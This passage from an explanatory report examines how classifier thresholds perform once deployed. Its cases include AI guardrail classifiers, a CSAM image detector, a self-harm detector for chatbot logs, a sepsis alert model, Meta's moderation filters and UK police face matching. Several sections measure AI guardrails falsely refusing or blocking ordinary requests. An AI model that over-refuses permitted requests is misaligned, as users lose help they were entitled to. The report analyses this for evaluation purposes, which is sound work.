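Starting the week of the reversal, flagged requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, and software that called the model directly received a reason for the refusal.

### Constitutional classifiers on test questions and real traffic

Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which were based on the same type of written constitution but covered a much narrower area, show how much a refusal rate depends on the questions. An early version wrongly flagged 26% of the expert chemistry questions in GPQA. The improved system in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's own traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Because the two figures come from different versions, the questions don't explain the whole gap. But few chatbot users ask graduate-level chemistry questions, so a test made up entirely of them will give a far higher rate than ordinary traffic.

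The 2026 successor from Cunningham and colleagues refused at most 0.073% of real traffic, somewhat less than the public chat log had suggested. These rates are far lower than Fable 5's, but they are measured per exchange, while Fable 5's is measured per session. If a session contained ten exchanges, each with an independent 0.07% chance of a false flag, about 0.7% of sessions would contain one. A rate near 5% would still be several times higher. Most of that difference probably comes from the policy, because Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of requests about biological weapons, whereas the Fable 5 classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry and a wide range of cybersecurity work. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the newer classifiers perform worse.

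### OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms can recognise known images by their digital fingerprints, but need a classifier for new ones. The classifier's model card, a document about its training and performance, covers offline and online evaluation separately (OpenAI, 2026).

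The developer tests the classifier offline on a stored collection of labelled images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives abuse reports in the United States, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on material from past cases. Such a collection includes abusive images that the classifier missed as well as those it caught, so it can be used to measure the true positive rate (TPR), the share of abusive images that the classifier flags. When the classifier runs on images that people upload, checking its flags gives only the precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive.

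Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on user uploads, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also claimed that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If 1,000 flags had contained 100 abusive images, 520 flags would now contain the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to about 19%.

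The new tool ranks images better than the old one, since nearly all the flags that disappeared were harmless. It also spares reviewers a lot of distressing work. But the comparison shows only that the new tool finds as many abusive images as the old one, not that it finds most of them. Both tools could miss the same abusive uploads without changing the result.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported very different figures:

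| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold, on this company's uploads |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often staff took one particular action |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | TPR for one type of material |

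These three figures measure different things, so they can't be compared as grades for the same classifier. A higher threshold usually raises precision, so fal's 72% is weak evidence about flags with moderate scores. A ban depends on a company's own rules and on what else it knows about the account, so invideo AI's figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the flags were wrong. SafetyKit's 90% doesn't measure how many harmless drawings the classifier flagged.

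The classifier's offline results also varied by race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that its main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black people, roughly two and a half to four times the 9.7% to 15.5% it missed for the other groups.

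A single average would hide this and would transfer badly between platforms. In a hypothetical example, the true positive rate is 61.3% for images tagged as Black and 87% for all others. The same classifier at the same threshold would catch 84% of abusive images on a platform where the first group makes up 10% of them, but 72% on a platform where it makes up 60%.

Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, which no other provider has done for a classifier of this type, and expect it to investigate the cause. They caution that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's, probably perform differently. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the images the classifier now misses, but would add false flags in every group. Better training data could narrow the gap without adding false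 flags, but OpenAI depends on other organisations for that data.

### A self-harm detector moved from forum posts to chat logs

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a detector on posts from two Reddit forums, one for people with suicidal thoughts and one for teenagers. They then tested it on 20,000 log entries from an internal IBM platform, which contained users' prompts and language models' answers. Five people had labelled each entry, and the researchers kept only those on which all five agreed.

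| | Forum posts | Same posts, reworded by a model | Chat logs | Chat logs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases caught (TPR) | 96.0% | 69.9% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| Harmless cases flagged (FPR) | 1.77% | 1.87% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 97.3% | 30.2% | 82.2% |

The abstract describes such detectors as almost unusable because they falsely refuse so often. The results on the logs point instead to a problem with missed harmful entries. The false positive rate was only about a fifth of the rate on the forum posts. According to the published percentages, 89 of the 20,000 entries were harmful, and the detector caught 32 of them, missed 57, and falsely flagged 74 other entries.

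Precision fell because only 0.4% of the log entries were about self-harm, compared with about half of the forum test posts. If the detector had kept its forum error rates, it would have raised about 350 false flags on the logs, and its precision would have been about 20%, lower than the actual 30%. A team that judged the detector by users' complaints about needless refusals might have raised the threshold, and so missed even more people in distress.

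The change of wording explains some of the misses. When a model reworded the forum posts, the TPR fell by 26 points and the FPR hardly moved. Zhang and Ren conclude that machine-written text differs from text written by people, and they report that over 98% of the reworded posts stayed close in meaning to the originals by an automatic measure. But that measure can miss a lot. In one of their published examples, the reworded post leaves out several sentences about loneliness, so the detector had less evidence to use.

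To improve the detector, the researchers ran it on the platform's logs, had people check the flagged entries, and collected the false positives. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they added the false positives to the training data as a third, neutral class. False flags on the test logs fell from 74 to 18, and the number of harmful entries caught rose from 32 to 83.

It is surprising that harmless examples reduced misses so much. The first detector may have learned to distinguish two forums, as the image classifier in Shafaei and colleagues' experiment had learned to distinguish two datasets. Ordinary log entries would then have forced it to learn more about self-harm itself. But Zhang and Ren don't report keeping the 20,000 test entries out of the collection that supplied the new training data, so overlap between the test and training data may explain part of the improvement.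 They also required unanimous labels, which removed the ambiguous cases, where a deployed detector would make more mistakes.

### Launch procedures that limit the damage

Each of these teams had to choose a threshold without fully knowing the traffic, and they used several procedures to reduce the harm from a bad choice.

A developer with an existing product can run a silent trial, scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. OpenAI's 48% is this kind of figure, an estimate of what the new classifier would have flagged among real uploads. The trial gives the flag rate on actual users but can't show how attackers will respond, because it does nothing they could respond to. It also works less well for a new, more capable model, since users may bring it tasks they never gave the old one.

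**Fallback instead of refusal.** Anthropic's visible fallback gives the user an answer and shows which model wrote it. Users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses instead and they can reword the request. Fallback only suits dangers that grow with the model's ability. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the internal reasoning of these two models outright. When people look for abusive material in ChatGPT, OpenAI shows a warning, removes the flagged conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, with longer restrictions for repeated violations. A false flag there locks the user out for a day, so the threshold needs more care than one that triggers a fallback.

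Anthropic released its first model of this class to selected cyberdefenders in April 2026, two months before the general launch. Security and life-science organisations can now get fewer restrictions through its verification programmes. Vetting lowers the share of harmful requests, so a flag on a vetted user is more likely to be false, and a looser threshold makes sense for that group. But the group's traffic is a poor guide to the general public's. Cyberdefenders send many requests that resemble attacks, and few of the medical questions that filled the complaints about Fable 5's biology filter.

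**Human review.** OpenAI offers its image classifier only to organisations whose applications it approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that these organisations need a way to review flagged images and report them to the national center. A person therefore checks flagged images before they are reported, and each organisation can set a threshold that its reviewers can keep up with. Review protects people from false accusations but does not catch images that the classifier misses.

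With the June launch, Anthropic began storing all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it uses the data to defend against new attacks and find false positives, logs each time a person looks at the data, and doesn't train new Claude models on it. Without stored traffic, Anthropic would have nothing to sample for labels and no record of what was happening when a drift alarm went off. Some businesses choose a supplier because it stores no data. In September, Anthropic introduced a scheme for them that it says is equivalent to storing no data but still lets it police misuse.

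## Borrowed thresholds in medicine, content moderation and policing

Hospitals and police forces usually buy their detectors from a vendor, and a threshold that suited the vendor's data may not suit theirs. Meta builds its own classifiers, but in October 2023 a war changed what people were posting, so Meta lowered the classifiers' thresholds within days. Independent tests have measured how the hospital and police thresholds perform, but the reports on Meta's thresholds give no error rates.

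### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic Systems released in 2018, gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built it on 405,000 patient encounters and recommended a range of thresholds.

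*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, using a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's range. The model alerted staff to 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. The paper's counts imply a TPR of 33% and an FPR of 17%, so a patient with sepsis was only about twice as likely to set off the alarm as one without. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

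Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap mainly to how Epic labeled its data. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. A model can do well on such data by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which is of little use to the doctor. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later test of this problem, in which the AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

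Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each health system has to set its own. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would still have missed at least the two thirds of patients it already missed. Epic also pointed to 183 patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. That is a benefit, but staff would have received alerts about 38 patients for each of the 183. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

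### The same threshold during the pandemic

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted how often a sepsis model would alert staff at a fixed threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day.

| 24 hospitals, daily figures | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
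| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This can explain why a larger share of patients set off alerts, but not why the number of alerts rose by 43%, because having fewer healthy patients cannot add alerts. The new patients must have set off many of the alerts.

The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether more patients had sepsis or whether COVID-19 merely produced similar readings. Even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

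The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. Counting alerts needs no labels and would have given an early warning, since the share of patients with an alert had already reached 15% two weeks after the first case.

### The new version still needs local thresholds

Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, with a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Ninety-five health care organisations were using the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

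Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. It did better than the original in all four. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, from 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
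| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| FPR | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. All four systems had already fine-tuned the model on their own patients, so local training doesn't remove the need for a local threshold. The table also shows that precision depends on the base rate. MetroHealth's FPR was only a third of Oregon's, but its precision was lower because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

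The 60% leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because Epic advises against using scores that early. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the TPR there to about 42%. The study's definition of sepsis also depends partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and cultures, a weakness that is hard to avoid. An alert may have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate.

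*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at three hospitals near Boston without training it on local data. The model ran silently, so it couldn't influence the doctors. With a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, it caught 62% of cases and flagged about six patients without sepsis for every patient with it. When the researchers judged each prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

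The threshold also worked differently for young and old patients. Among patients without sepsis, it flagged about 32% of those over 69 but only 0.8% of those under 34. It caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group and 35% in the younger one. Two hospitals could therefore use the same model and threshold, and the one with older patients could have more false alarms while the other missed a larger share of cases.

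Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, but this may worsen predictive performance. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC of the individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that an early false alert often silences a later one that would have been useful.

### Meta's thresholds after 7 October 2023

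After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent and graphic posts surged on Meta's platforms. Meta responded by lowering the thresholds at which its classifiers for hate speech, incitement and harassment removed content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, according to *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. Meta had too few human reviewers at the time. It expected the lower thresholds to miss fewer violations but remove more harmless posts by mistake. It had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

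Meta went further with comments from the Palestinian territories. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article based partly on internal documents, reports that managers tightened Instagram's filters across the region, and then again only for the Palestinian territories. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the article, the first change lowered the threshold from 80% to 40%, and the second lowered it to 25%.

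Meta told the Journal that more Palestinian comments broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. Some Muslim employees objected in an internal forum. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* reports that an engineer also warned that the change might introduce a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta confirmed the change to the BBC and called it a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content". It said it had since reversed its wartime measures, but did not say when.

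If the scores were accurate probabilities, the cost rule from the previous section would justify an 80% threshold when acting on a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving a harmful one up. A 40% threshold corresponds to leaving the harmful comment up being one and a half times as bad as acting on the harmless one, and a 25% threshold to it being three times as bad. War is a good reason to worry more about incitement. But to justify lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% for Palestinian comments, missing a harmful one would have to do twice as much damage, relative to the harm of a wrong removal, as missing a harmful Israeli or Lebanese one.

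Meta's own reason doesn't quite justify lowering the threshold either. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a place with more hateful comments will already have more comments scoring above 40%. A lower threshold removes a larger share of the hateful comments, but the additional comments it removes are more likely to be harmless than those already removed.

A better defence would be that the classifier scored Palestinian comments too low, so that 25% there meant the same as 40% elsewhere. There were reasons to doubt the scores. Meta had commissioned BSR, a consultancy, to examine its moderation during a 2021 outbreak of violence. The Intercept (2022) quotes BSR's finding that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, because the dialect is less common and the training labels came from human reviewers who often didn't know it well. IFEX, a network of free-expression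 groups, quotes BSR's explanation that weak enforcement in Hebrew was "largely due to the lack of a Hebrew classifier". In 2023, according to the Journal, Meta still lacked enough Hebrew data for some of its tools to work well.

But a less accurate classifier may score comments too high as easily as too low. Meta could have found out which by having speakers of the dialect label a few hundred comments that scored between 25% and 40%, and comparing the share of violations with the share among similar comments from elsewhere. Meta didn't mention any such check in its replies. The BBC found that engagement with 20 Palestinian news organisations on Facebook fell by 77% in the year after the attack, while engagement with 20 Israeli ones rose by 37%. Those figures are for news pages on a different platform, so they are weak evidence about the errors of Instagram's comment filter.

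Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024 it launched a system that detects Arabic dialects and sends posts to reviewers who are likely to understand them. This routing should also improve the labels for future classifiers. Because it had other priorities, the company dropped another of BSR's recommendations, which was to track the prevalence of posts that attack particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. Without those figures, it will be harder to tell which groups a future threshold change protects.

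### Face searches in the Police National Database

British police use the Police National Database to compare photographs of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office provides the software, made by Cognitec, and police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A search returns a list of faces whose similarity scores exceed a threshold. A trained operator and an investigating officer then check the matches.

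The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, reports its test of this software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 people, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, to search about 180,000 custody photographs. The collection included the person in some searches but not in others, where any match was false.

| Threshold | True matches found | Searches with a false match, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
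|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to produce a false match as one for a white woman. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women is based on roughly one false match in 800 searches, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The person falsely matched is usually from the same group as the person in the photograph, so innocent Black women in the database bear most of the risk.

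A higher threshold nearly removes this gap. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold but reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

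Those percentages combine true and false matches, so they don't show how many real suspects the police lost. On NPL's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes every false match and loses about 7% of the true ones. If the police had made that exact change with the same results, about 15% of searches before the change would have returned a true match. The rest of the 56%, or 41% of all searches, would have returned only false matches.

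The real loss of true matches was probably larger. Police often search with stills from security cameras or phones, and a poor picture of the right person tends to score lower than the good photographs in the test. The council could settle much of this by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds. Its documents show that it valued the lost leads, but the reported figures don't measure how many were useful.

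The Home Office and the council refuse to say which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In NPL's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office describes the problem as affecting "a limited set of circumstances".

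Even when the threshold is known, NPL's figures may not match the rate of false matches in real use. The police search a collection about 100 times as large as the one in the test, which gives a wrong face many more chances to score highly. NPL also warns that the threshold may need adjusting for the quality of the photographs. The pattern of false matches also depends on whom the police search for. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches. Their share fell to 9% when the searches were weighted to match arrest figures, because the police arrest far more men. The weighting doesn't lower the risk of a false match in any single search for a Black woman.

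The Home Office says that the two human checks protect people from wrong matches, and that it has bought a new algorithm with settings at which NPL found no significant differences between groups. It has also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Cognitec replied that newer versions of its software were already available (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match. The Information Commissioner's Office said it was "disappointing" that it had not heard about the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

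### A threshold from another company's software

Essex Police used live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, and said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups fairly. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that this figure came from NPL's test of NEC's NeoFace, whereas Essex used Corsight's software. ID Tech notes that 0.6 was NeoFace's default and the threshold that London's Metropolitan Police used.

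NPL warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. A score of 0.6 may be strict for one algorithm and lax for another, much as 60 degrees means different things in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Small changes mattered even within NeoFace, where NPL found a significant imbalance in false matches between groups at 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

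Tests of the Corsight software came later. Essex operated it at a threshold of 55, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100. At that threshold, the software found between 86% and 94% of the people on the watchlist in NPL's test, depending on the group, but only 50.7% in a University of Cambridge study that used paid actors. False alerts were very rare, so the main problem at this threshold was missed people. In that study, the software also recognised men and Black participants more often than others, although NPL had found no significant differences.

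Both tests could be right. NPL reused the dataset from its earlier test of NeoFace, so its conditions may have differed from those in the test with actors. Essex Police (2026) reports that environmental conditions affected how well the software identified people in both studies. NPL also counts a system as fair if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, a standard that is easier to meet when the test is small.

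Essex Police says it paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge study and waited for NPL's results. It emphasises that NPL found no significant bias at thresholds of 55, 60 or 65, and far fewer false alerts than the national limit of one per 1,000 faces. The force has not shown that 0.6 was a good threshold for its software when it adopted it, but it now has evidence from that software.

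### Local tests, changed conditions and policy choices

| Case | Would a labelled local test have revealed the problem? | Did conditions change after launch? | Was it a choice about whom to burden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sepsis model in Michigan | Yes, and one did | Not as the main cause | Partly: staff time against missed patients |
| Sepsis alerts in spring 2020 | Not with patients from 2019 | Yes | No |
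| Meta's comment filter | It would have measured errors in each dialect | Yes | Yes |
| Police National Database | Yes, and NPL's test found it without local data | Not as the main cause | Yes, once the police knew |
| Essex Police | Yes, and the actors' test did | No, the figure came from other software from the start | No sign of it |

The Michigan hospitals could easily have discovered their problem before launch by testing the model on a random sample of 1,000 stays. About 7% of stays involved sepsis, so the sample would have included around 70 cases. If the model caught a third of them, the hospitals could have been 95% confident that its TPR was below about 45%. Testing a monitor for harm that occurs once in 10,000 messages is far harder. Hospitals also learn fairly soon who had sepsis, while the police may never learn whether a face match was right.

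A better test before launch would not have prepared the hospitals for the pandemic. The base-rate formula from the section on target traffic would have been unreliable too, because the new disease had probably changed the scores of patients without sepsis. Pausing the alerts was reasonable while nobody knew how to interpret them.

The police already had test results when they lowered their threshold again, so a lack of data cannot explain that decision. The forces wanted more leads, and other people bore the consequences of the false ones. Meta's choice was less clear-cut, since it was trying to protect people from incitement during a war, but it also exposed one group of users to the extra errors.

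The vendors and providers left much of the responsibility with the users. Epic said hospitals must set their own thresholds. In Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), a Home Office minister says the department, as the provider of the system, commissioned the NPL tests so that police forces could assure themselves that they were meeting their equality duties. This only works if the users have labelled data and are willing to act on it. Who receives the false alarms also matters. Michigan's nurses received theirs directly, and the hospital paused the alerts within weeks, but someone whom the software wrongly lists as a possible suspect will usually never find out, and so cannot complain.
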